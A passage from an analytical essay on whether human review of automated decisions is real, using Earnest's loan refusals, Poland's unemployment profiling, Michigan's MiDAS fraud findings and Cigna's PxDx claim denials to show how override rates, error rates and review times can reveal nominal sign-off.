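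The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office enforced that duty against Earnest, a student loan company, in a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025. The allegations in the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* show in unusual detail how a lender can give reasons that have little to do with its decisions. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

When Earnest employees refused an application, they picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used educational variables such as degree type and school rank, but versions of the menu left some of these out. If the true reason was missing, they picked another one. An applicant whose school had lowered her score could receive a letter that gave a different reason, and might spend a year fixing a problem that hadn't affected the decision.

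Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. Sometimes it failed to produce a specific one, so the company sent the file to an employee, who had to work out why the separate model that had refused the applicant had done so. He could find a plausible ground for refusal in the file, but he had no insight into that model and couldn't know whether the ground was the real one. Because he was explaining a decision he hadn't made, his explanation is evidence that someone handled the file, but not that a person made the decision.

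The settlement requires Earnest to use interpretable models and to have methods for checking that each reason in every letter is accurate. Earnest must also record the model's prediction for each application and how it used that prediction. These are sensible remedies for false reasons, but they improve the explanation of the software's decision without requiring a person to make that decision. A lender could comply fully with the American duty to give reasons without having any human reviewers.

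Earnest also shows that real human discretion can be a problem. Until 2018 its underwriters could overrule the model in practice, although written policy required approval from a senior credit officer or committee. They might, for example, give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes, and the company had no practice for recording why an underwriter had departed from the model. Because these underwriters could change outcomes and did, they would have passed a test meant to catch nominal sign-off more easily than most. Written reasons would have been useful here too, as a check on the underwriters.

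### One refusal, two explanations

Suppose that the hypothetical lender must now have a clerk write a reason for each refusal. Its software recommends refusing an applicant because of "irregular income" and "high existing commitments". It has seen her bank data but not the letter from her employer that she attached. One clerk writes:

> We have refused your application because your income is irregular and your existing commitments are high. We decided this after a careful individual review of your circumstances.

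Another clerk writes:

> Your account shows no salary for four of the last twelve months. Your employer explained in a letter that you were on parental leave, so we disregarded the gap. We refused because your rent and car loan take €1,450 of your €1,900 monthly income, and the new instalment of €260 would leave you with €190.

The first clerk may have read the whole file, but nothing in his letter suggests he did. He added only a claim of review to the software's output. The second clerk used a document the software never had and rejected one of the software's two grounds. Her letter also gives the applicant something to correct. If the applicant paid off the car loan last month, she can say so, and the lender would have to reconsider.

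A regulator could collect a few hundred such letters and look for repetition. If 470 out of 500 contain only the software's phrases, the clerks probably aren't adding anything. This test is easy to run because the applicants already have the letters, so the regulator needs no access to the office. But repetition isn't proof, because many people are refused for the same ordinary reason, such as having too much debt, and a careful clerk may describe it in the same words each time. Checking the letters against the files would be stronger evidence, because a clerk who read an applicant's file would probably have caught a mention of a car loan she never had.

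Time is another reason to expect the duty to work. The lender refuses 500 applications a day. If each specific reason takes five minutes to write, the three clerks need almost 42 hours a day and have 24 between them. The lender would have to hire more people or find a way to write the letters faster.

A language model with access to the attachments could write the second letter in seconds, including the remark about parental leave, and could phrase each of the 500 letters differently. The clerk would then approve the recommendation and the letter with the same click. A few years ago, a specific and accurate reason was fairly good evidence that a person had looked at the case, but now it mainly shows that something processed the whole file. Nominal sign-off can therefore go undetected when the reasons are good, though poor reasons can still expose it.

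A ready-made draft might even make the clerk worse at spotting a wrong recommendation, as readable explanations did with the clinicians who chose antidepressants. She would read a coherent story before forming her own view.

The order of the work could therefore matter more than the written reasons. A lender could have clerks note their own decision and main reason before they see the software's recommendation. They couldn't then copy an answer unless they used another AI system, and the records would show any disagreement with the software. This takes longer because clerks have to assess each file from scratch, which takes 15 minutes in the lender's case instead of ten. The lender could limit it to a random tenth of its refusals, or 50 a day, which would take 12.5 hours. It could also use this sample to help find out whether writing reasons improves the decisions at all, by having only half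 of the clerks write them and comparing how many known mistakes each half caught.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

A duty to give reasons can also make review worse if it applies to only one of the reviewer's options. The UK's immigration ministry, the Home Office, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. The tool's training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and cases under the settlement scheme for EU citizens. An official then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

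The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about IPIC after a year of freedom of information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from approving whatever the tool recommends.

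Suppose an official handles 40 cases a day and must spend five minutes explaining each recommendation she rejects. If she rejects one in four, she spends 50 minutes a day writing explanations, while a colleague who accepts everything spends none and looks more productive. An official who only slightly doubts a recommendation therefore has a good reason to accept it, and the tool's override rate will then fall even if its recommendations haven't improved.

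Privacy International opposes the tool, and we can't tell from its design how often officials accept bad recommendations. The rule also has a respectable purpose, since explanations for rejections can show the developers where a tool goes wrong, and they discourage officials from overruling it out of prejudice. Massachusetts objected to Earnest's underwriters partly because nobody recorded why they made exceptions. The Home Office's rule is harmful because officials can accept a recommendation without explaining why.

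Outsiders can't easily measure the effect because the Home Office withheld details of what IPIC recommends, arguing that migrants could use them to game the system. The ICO, Britain's data protection and freedom of information regulator, upheld the remaining redactions. In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about the tool's use of personal data (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, lists IPIC among a growing number of AI tools that the British immigration system is testing or using.

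The obvious fix is to require the official to give a reason when she agrees with the tool as well. With 40 cases at five minutes each, she would spend three hours and 20 minutes a day writing, which the Home Office would probably consider too much. She could instead write one sentence naming the fact in the file that best supports her decision and one naming the fact that weighs most strongly against it. At one minute per case, this would take 40 minutes a day. She could still ask a language model for both sentences, but agreeing with the tool would no longer save her any time, because she would need the same note whether she accepted or rejected its result.

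## Welfare and unemployment benefits: what override rates reveal

Between 2014 and 2019, software at Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories. As at the Home Office, counsellors had to type in a justification only if they disagreed with a result. The labour ministry found that counsellors had changed 0.58% of the results, or about one in 170.

An override rate depends on both how often the software was wrong and how carefully people checked it. The ministry counted only the changes, so its figures can't establish that this was nominal sign-off on a national scale, though it may well have been.

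### How Poland sorted the unemployed

The software gave each person a "profile of assistance" based on 24 questions. It filled in eight from data the job centre already held, such as age, education and length of unemployment. A counsellor answered the other sixteen during an interview by ticking preset options. The ministry kept the formula secret until an administrative court ruled in 2016 that it was public information.

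According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, the formula gave each answer or combination of answers between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people who seemed harder to employ. The software sorted the points into two variables, one for how unlikely a person was to find a job and one for how willing they seemed to take one. It then added them up, applied coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries.

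People in profile I, the most employable, mainly got job placement. Those in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. About a third of the unemployed were in profile III. They were excluded from all the regular programmes, and job centres rarely ran the special ones meant for them. Nobody could appeal, and the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from the people answering it to stop them from gaming the result.

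Officially the software only advised, and the counsellor decided. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, give several reasons why counsellors rarely overrode it. Writing a justification took time, and each counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average. The ministry could also inspect the changes, and an on-screen warning reminded counsellors that the system recorded every change. They did know how to change a profile, since 49.3% of them had done it at least once.

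The 0.58% comes from a letter the ministry sent to job centre directors in 2015. Other evidence suggests that clerks' practice was more mixed. The Panoptykon Foundation (2016), a Polish digital rights group, based its profiling report on statistics from 100 job centres and interviews with officials and unemployed people. Niklas writes in *Profiling the unemployed*, an article based on that report, that many clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected.

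### What 0.58% can prove

Suppose the software makes 10,000 recommendations and counsellors change 58 of them. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the counsellors have corrected at most 58 of 500 errors, or 11.6%. If 0.5% are wrong, they may have corrected all 50 errors and also changed eight correct recommendations.

| Recommendations that are wrong | Errors in 10,000 | Largest share of errors that 58 overrides can correct |
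| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 50 | 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 58% |
| 5% | 500 | 11.6% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 2.9% |

These are upper limits. At any of these error rates, the counsellors might also have changed 58 correct results and caught nothing.

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *o* the override rate, and *p* the share of overrides that correct an error. Reviewers then catch *p* × *o* / *e* of the errors. A regulator who gets the override rate from a firm still has to find *e* and *p* some other way. In Poland *p* may have been low. The ministry's handbook told counsellors they could change a profile if a person's attitude didn't match their answers, so some changes may have been aimed at people who seemed unmotivated.

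The counsellors changed 0.58% of the software's results, so they could have raised or lowered accuracy by at most 0.58 percentage points, however often the software was wrong. They either left most of its errors in place or had few to correct.

It's hard to say which of these was true in Poland, because there was no standard for judging whether a profile was correct. The law required help "appropriate" to a person's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had tuned the formula to a quota, with 60% of the unemployed in profile II and 20% in each of the others. The ministry later quietly changed the quota to 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect how more than 10% of the unemployed were classified.

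The new quota allows a rough estimate of the errors anyway. If each person has one correct profile, and the two versions of the formula put 10% of people in different profiles, then at least one version is wrong about each of these people. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 10%, so one version misplaced at least 5% of the unemployed. If counsellors were using that version when the ministry counted their changes, they corrected at most 11.6% of its errors. But that version may have been the earlier one, in which case the later one might have been very accurate.

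Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that unemployed people at most of the job centres it inspected had trouble understanding some of the questions, which could also have led to the wrong profile (Flaszyńska, 2020, *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*). A counsellor who checked the result against the recorded answers would have found nothing wrong.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur also cite a later override rate of "below 4 per cent". That is still low, but if the system were wrong 5% of the time, counsellors who overrode 4% of its decisions could have corrected up to 80% of its errors. A regulator would therefore need to know what period each figure covers and how overrides were counted before drawing conclusions from either.

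### Overrides that nobody counts

Counsellors could also influence the result before there was anything to override. Homelessness wasn't among the 22 possible answers to a question about why a person found it difficult to take up work. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if she thought the only problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Counsellors could also make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

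Answers ticked in this way didn't count as overrides, so the 0.58% understates how much the counsellors decided. But their involvement didn't always amount to careful review. In 2015, 69% of the interviews took four minutes or less, and counsellors sometimes skipped questions because they thought they knew the answer.

A legal minimum override rate would be easy to meet without any review. If the hypothetical lender had to override 5% of its software's recommendations, its three clerks could reverse 250 of the 5,000 at random each day, mostly replacing correct decisions with wrong ones. The lender would probably reverse decisions on borderline applications instead, because those reversals would cost it least, but nobody would have to read those files either.

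In June 2018 the Polish Constitutional Tribunal struck down the rules on profiling because a ministerial regulation, not a statute, specified which personal data the job centres could use. The counsellors' low override rate was not the reason the scheme ended. Parliament then abolished the profiles with effect from June 2019. Job centres could still use a revised questionnaire, but they no longer had to calculate a score.

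By then the ministry had known for years that job centres were unhappy with the system. In its 2016 survey of 327 of them, which Flaszyńska summarises, 54.1% considered profiling too inflexible and 44.6% said it didn't help them direct assistance better. Their main complaint was the limited help available in each profile. Still, a counsellor could have avoided some of those limits by moving a person to profile II, so the low override rate can't simply mean that staff were satisfied.

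### Michigan went back and counted the errors

Unlike Poland, Michigan re-examined the decisions. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. MiDAS could issue a fraud finding and a penalty without human involvement, though the agency referred some cases to an investigator. In 2024, people wrongly accused of fraud were due to receive a $20 million settlement (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024).

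The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 cases in which the accused hadn't appealed:

| Who made the original finding | Findings | Reversed | Approximate number reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The software, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

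Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) explains that a higher figure of 93%, which still circulates, comes from an earlier review that covered only some of the cases. A reversal doesn't always mean the person was owed the money. In most of the reversed cases, the agency decided that people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud.

The investigators' findings were still wrong almost half the time. They seem to have done much better than the software alone, but they may have received stronger cases. About 12,650 of the findings they let stand survived the later review. If only 15% of the accusations sent to them had been justified, as in the cases the software decided by itself, they would have needed at least 84,000 cases to reach that number, and would have had to dismiss about 62,000 of them, an override rate of 73%. Michigan Public put the total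 number of fraud cases that the system flagged at only 53,633. The state's counts changed over time, so this isn't conclusive, but much of the difference in accuracy probably comes from which cases the investigators got.

The agency could settle the matter by publishing how many accusations its investigators dismissed. Its review covered only people who had received a penalty, so the figures exclude anyone an investigator cleared. Poland therefore has an override rate but no good error rate, while Michigan has a good error rate but no override rate.

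*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on the cases with staff involvement, shows that in 72% of the reversals the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a waitress earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, her wages come to about $460 a week, so she appears to have worked while claiming. Even an investigator with plenty of time would have confirmed the accusation if they followed this practice. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, and the agency then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers often didn't, so some of the reversed accusations may have been true.

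Other errors were easier to catch. In 15% of the reversals, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant, which suggests that a phone call at the time might have been enough. In another 5%, or about 340 cases, it found there had been no overpayment. These cases look most like nominal sign-off, because a claimant can't have obtained an overpayment by fraud if there wasn't one.

Since August 2015 only staff have been allowed to make fraud findings, but complaints continued. In 2021 a lawyer for claimants told Bridge Michigan that he still got calls every day from people having problems with MiDAS similar to those of earlier years. His callers are not a random sample, but according to the agency's own earlier figures, investigators had approved some findings that were wrong.

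Michigan now also uses AI in its food-aid programme. According to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), the tool helps staff go through cases line by line and check the payment before the money goes out. The state has a better basis for judging its reviewers here, because federal rules already require it to re-check a random sample of cases, and its share of the costs will depend on the error rate. It could compare that error rate with the share of the tool's suggestions that staff reject.

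### Agencies that reply that a human decides

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to select benefit claims for fraud checks. One model covers advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that the department's own fairness analysis of this model had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department replied that a human still made the final decision on each payment. The campaign group Big Brother Watch has since accused the government of refusing to answer key questions about potential discrimination by its models.

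The department's reply may be true, but it concerns the payment, not the selection for a check. If officials cleared 70% of the claims that the software flags, their override rate would be far higher than in Poland, which would be good evidence that they look at the files. But as with Uber's temporary blocks, some harm would occur before a human stepped in. The people they cleared would still have had to wait while someone investigated them, and if the software wrongly selects one group more often, that group waits more often.

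Austria's employment service made a similar argument in court. It planned to use an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups by their estimated chances of finding work. The Austrian data protection authority prohibited this in 2020, but a federal court lifted the ban a few months later because counsellors would make the final decision. In December 2023 the country's supreme administrative court overturned that judgment, applying the test from the SCHUFA case. It sent the case back to the lower court to determine how heavily counsellors' decisions would depend on the algorithm's score.

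An override rate is much more useful for this test than for judging review quality. If counsellors accept 99.42% of the results, the software determines nearly every outcome, and a regulator can show this without knowing the error rate.

Sweden's social insurance agency stopped using a risk profile for benefit claims before the country's data protection authority had finished inspecting it, and had no plans to resume, according to Computer Weekly. Withdrawing the profile helps future claimants but may leave open whether the staff's checks had protected earlier ones.

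### Experiments on officials

Experiments let researchers control what the software recommends and see when people follow it. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three such studies in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction along with warning signs from other sources. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so this study found no automation bias.

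The second study, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants also followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the person's group, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, and the stereotype effect didn't appear. This study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. If so, the effect could return as memories of the scandal fade.

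Selective use of advice may not show up in an overall override rate. A rate of 5% could be the average of 9% for one group of claimants and 1% for another of the same size. A regulator should therefore ask for the rate by group, although a difference could also mean that the software makes more mistakes about one group.

In the Joint Research Centre's experiments with 1,400 professionals, which the EDPS cites, participants followed fair and unfair recommendations about equally often. Their override rates would therefore have been similar for both systems, and someone who saw only those rates couldn't have told which system discriminated.

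Evidence from a real office is more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made the software show wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other information about the allegation, which may be why they noticed the errors.

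Comparing override rates for correct and wrong recommendations is much more informative than a single override rate. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, two very different reviewers can each override about 4% of all recommendations. One overrides 4% of the correct recommendations and 4% of the wrong ones, which adds nothing. The other overrides 1% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones, so she is clearly reviewing them.

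### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules on human oversight can do harm even when agencies obey them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Human oversight then gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt software that would be unacceptable by itself, on the grounds that an official will catch the errors, and can blame that official for any he misses.

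Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan. Under such a rule, the Polish ministry would have had to define a wrong profile and then test whether counsellors could recognise one.

The Allegheny study is an objection, since staff there did catch errors. *How Context Matters*, which uses the Polish profiling system as its case, also argues that research has focused too much on people's cognitive limits, and that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology shape how well frontline staff oversee software. On this view, Poland could have improved oversight with the same counsellors, for example by giving them more time and removing the on-screen warning. Green could reply that agencies have little reason to pay for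 this if the law already accepts staff signatures.

There is also a legal objection, which is that a rule on human involvement can expose a bad system as well as legitimise it, depending largely on who has to prove that the review was real. Uber's drivers won in Amsterdam because the GDPR bans solely automated decisions and the company couldn't show that its reviewers had influenced the decisions. Without that rule, the drivers would have had a weaker case. Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency before anyone is harmed, which seems better than leaving it to a lawsuit years later.

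Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that nobody can put a meaningful error rate on general-purpose AI, because it produces open-ended text with no agreed standard of correctness. This problem is serious for a summary of a witness statement, for example, but less serious for a benefit decision, because a language model's recommendation to pay or refuse is still right or wrong under the rules, even if some cases are disputed.

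Using a second AI system to estimate the errors can fail because similar systems can make the same mistakes, as Yorke (2026) shows in *Beyond accuracy*. She had eight configurations of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 parliamentary questions into 21 topics. All eight agreed on about three quarters of the questions, but in 191 of those cases, roughly one in five, their shared answer differed from that of the human coders. Newer models would probably do better, and the human coders may have made mistakes too. But an agency that treated agreement between similar systems as proof of correctness would have missed all 191 disagreements with the human coders.

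Yorke also simulated a rule that refers an output to a human if the model's confidence score is below 0.99. Depending on the configuration, the rule referred between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs. An agency that refers only 0.9% of cases can't have an override rate above 0.9% of all its decisions, however good its reviewers are. The same agency could report a rate of 50% if it counted overrides as a share of referred cases only.

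The hypothetical lender could get a usable estimate of the software's error rate by having experienced staff decide a random sample of applications without seeing its recommendations. In a sample of 500, they would find about 25 errors if the software is wrong 5% of the time, and two or three if it is wrong 0.5% of the time. At 15 minutes per file, the review would take 125 hours, or about three weeks' work for one person.

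## Health insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each: review time as evidence

Review time is easier to interpret than an override rate because it doesn't require knowing the software's error rate. A doctor who spends one second on a claim hasn't reviewed it, even if the software was right. The best-known figures are for Cigna, a US insurer that covers or administers health plans for about 18 million people. In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

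### How PxDx turns a mismatch into a denial

PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis". After treating a patient, a doctor sends Cigna a bill with a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis. Software checks these against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If the codes match, it pays the claim automatically. If they don't, the claim goes into a batch for a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. The director signs the denials in bulk, and each patient gets a letter with the director's name on it.

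Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. But former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors who signed the denials saw no patient records and used no medical judgement. One of the doctors said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, also said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

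Before PxDx, Cigna paid many cheap claims without looking at them, because processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If an individual review had cost $200, reviewing them all would have cost about $3.6 million, and Cigna would have done better to keep paying for the test. A duty to review each denial can therefore protect patients even if the reviewers never disagree with the software, because it makes small denials unprofitable. (It would also make insurers pay for some tests that patients don't need.)

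### 300,000 claims in 100 hours

The figures come from internal spreadsheets, including a monthly scorecard that showed medical directors how many PxDx cases each had handled. Former Cigna doctors said these numbers were denials. Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about them. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month and 121,000 in the first two months of 2022. Two others denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 over the same two months.

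A regulator can test such figures with a simple inequality:

cases × minimum review time ≤ reviewers × working hours

If the left side is larger, the reviewers can't have given every case the minimum. The table assumes that a full-time doctor works about 333 hours in two months and does nothing but review claims.

| Time per claim | Work for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed for two months |
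| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 0.3 |
| 30 seconds | 2,500 hours | about 8 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | about 75 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 hours | about 150 |

The inequality can also be applied without measured review times. The doctor with 121,000 denials had at most 9.9 seconds for each on average, even if she spent every working hour on PxDx. In the same hours, she could have completed about 4,000 five-minute reviews. So even if Cigna is right that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, the scorecard alone is enough to rule out anything like a five-minute review for most of her claims.

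*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies the same constraint to patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI makes it easier to submit more material. It cites evidence that when promotions leave patent examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average. Naito also calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year and will eventually exceed reviewers' capacity, doubling the number of reviewers delays that by only 2.6 years. The model is theoretical and uncalibrated, but it's a good reason to repeat the test regularly, since a firm with enough reviewers today may not have enough in three years.

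To run the test, a regulator needs the number of decisions each reviewer signed and the hours they had for that work. Both should be in the firm's records, although reviewers' other duties can make the hours uncertain. The minimum time a review needs is harder to establish. The regulator could ask independent doctors to assess a few hundred of the same claims, with the same coverage policies, and time them. If even the fastest tenth took 90 seconds per claim, a firm would find it very hard to defend reviews that could have averaged at most ten seconds.

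### How the clock can mislead

An average review time can combine long reviews with very short ones. Suppose a doctor signs 1,000 denials in an eight-hour day, or one every 29 seconds. She may have spent five minutes on each of 80 difficult claims and about five seconds on each of the other 920, which could be a sensible way to divide her time. A regulator should ask for the time spent on each claim as well as the average.

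This can't justify the Cigna review times, however. If the doctors had spent all 100 hours on five-minute reviews, they would have reviewed 1,200 claims and had no time for the remaining 298,800.

A better excuse for a short review is that the cases are simple and nearly identical. If 500 bills for chemical peels arrive with only a cosmetic diagnosis, a doctor who knows the coverage policy may need a second or two to see that none qualifies. But then the person who wrote the policy made the decision, and the doctor only confirmed that the software had applied the policy. That would satisfy a law that requires a doctor to approve the criteria, but not one that requires a doctor to assess the patient.

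Logs can also overstate review time by counting minutes when a file is open but nobody is reading it. A doctor could open 50 files at once, leave for five minutes, and then sign them all. The log would show five minutes for each file, or more than four hours of review in five minutes. Comparing the log with her working hours would expose this if she did it all day. It wouldn't expose a doctor who decides in one second and then reads her email with the file open, as long as her daily total stays plausible. Doctors could therefore meet a legal minimum of five minutes without reviewing the file for that long, but the firm would still have to pay for those minutes, which would remove much of its financial reason to skip the review.

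A longer review may still be a bad one. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The doctor with 121,000 denials signed Cigna's letter refusing to pay the $350 bill. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor presumably took longer than 1.2 seconds but upheld the denial. The reason given was that van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

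### Cigna's defence

Cigna disputes most of this account. In its public statement, it describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as dermabrasion, chemical peels and vitamin D screening. The software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and the denials are less than 1% of all the company's claims. More than 200 diagnosis codes qualify a patient for a vitamin D test. A doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim with the right one, and either the doctor or the patient can appeal.

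The company also argues that PxDx doesn't deny anyone care, because the check happens after treatment. It says most patients pay nothing extra, since a doctor in Cigna's network shouldn't bill them for a rejected service. It adds that savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the plans, and that medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Cigna also says that Medicare, the federal programme that mainly insures people over 65, uses a similar process. ProPublica replies that the Medicare system rejects wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject claims on medical grounds.

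Cigna describes the review in more detail in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which it and a group of patients who sued it each set out their case. Cigna says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't offer another. It also says that the coverage policies already contain the scientific evidence, so doctors can work efficiently without researching each test from scratch.

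Some of these points are sound but don't address whether doctors had time to review the denials. The 94% covers claims that the software paid, which don't need a doctor. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, PxDx checked about five million claims in those two months. That would make it very useful for paying claims, but 300,000 denials would still carry the signature of a doctor who didn't have time to make the decision. The rate at which medical directors overrode the software on mismatches would be a better defence, but Cigna's public statement doesn't give it.

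The company also says that PxDx is simple sorting technology that involves no algorithm or AI. This seems irrelevant to whether a doctor reviewed the claim, and it helps Cigna only under a rule that applies solely to AI. In its formal answer to the patients' complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

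Cigna (2024) also relied on the ProPublica article in a motion to dismiss the lawsuit, quoting the statement that PxDx allowed the company to cheaply identify claims "that it had a right to deny". This may be true of most of the denials, since Cigna's policies exclude tests for many diagnoses. But a right to deny a claim after a doctor has assessed it doesn't allow Cigna to skip the assessment. The court had to decide whether the patients could sue over the denials or over the skipped assessments.

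### A medical director who only pushes the button

Six patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Judge Dale Drozd issued the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) on 31 March 2025. On a motion to dismiss, a judge mostly takes the patients' allegations as true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the ruling doesn't establish how long anyone spent on a claim.

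| Claim | Result | Patients who could continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment of the denied benefits | Dismissed, because nobody identified a plan term that covered their treatment | None |
| Breach of fiduciary duty under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits | Survived | Three of six |
| Breach of California's unfair competition law | Survived | Two of six |

The second claim survived because Cigna had promised in its own plans that "a Medical Director" decides whether care is medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, since even the patients said that doctors had used PxDx to deny the claims. Drozd assumed that Cigna had wide discretion to interpret its plans, but still found that it couldn't read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

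This promise also let the patients challenge nominal sign-off without first proving that the denials were wrong. They couldn't recover the benefits without pointing to a plan term that entitled them to the treatment, and none of them did. But to claim a breach of fiduciary duty, they only had to allege that Cigna hadn't followed the procedure it promised. If they win, the court could order Cigna to change how it handles such claims, which would help many more people than refunding three patients. However, an insurer can remove such a promise from next year's plan.

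Section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code already allowed only a competent licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, whatever a plan promises. In applying it, Drozd relied directly on the review time, reasoning that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, as the patients alleged, can't even oversee the algorithm. He also held that ERISA, which overrides many state laws on employee benefits, doesn't override this section because the section regulates insurance. One of his reasons was that a doctor's review makes an insurer likely to pay more claims.

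Three patients dropped out of both surviving claims because they couldn't show that PxDx had processed their bills. A Cigna doctor stated under oath that each PxDx denial comes with a separate letter and that the company hadn't sent one to these three, who had no evidence to the contrary. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it didn't substantiate what its reviewers had done. Cigna produced evidence only about which software it had used, and at this stage it didn't have to prove that anyone had read the other three patients' insurance claims.

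*Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025), a note by the insurance broker NFP, calls the ruling one of the first in a series of cases on insurers' use of such tools.

### What discovery has produced

After a case survives a motion to dismiss, it enters discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed by both sides in August 2026, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The patients' lawyers had questioned one official representative of the company and seven other Cigna witnesses, and planned to question a second representative in October. Only two of the original six patients were still named in the case. Under the proposed schedule, they would ask the court by 29 October to let them represent everyone in their position, and the last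 written arguments on that request would be due in March 2027. A parallel case in Connecticut uses much of the same evidence.

The stipulation doesn't mention review times, so it is no easier for the public to check either side's view of the 1.2 seconds. The documents may well contain the answer, since Cigna tracked its doctors' output in monthly scorecards. But journalists got a few columns of those scorecards only through a leak, and the patients had to sue for them, in a case now in its fourth year. An insurance regulator could request the same columns by letter. Healthcare Dive reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee and state and federal regulators began looking into PxDx in 2023.

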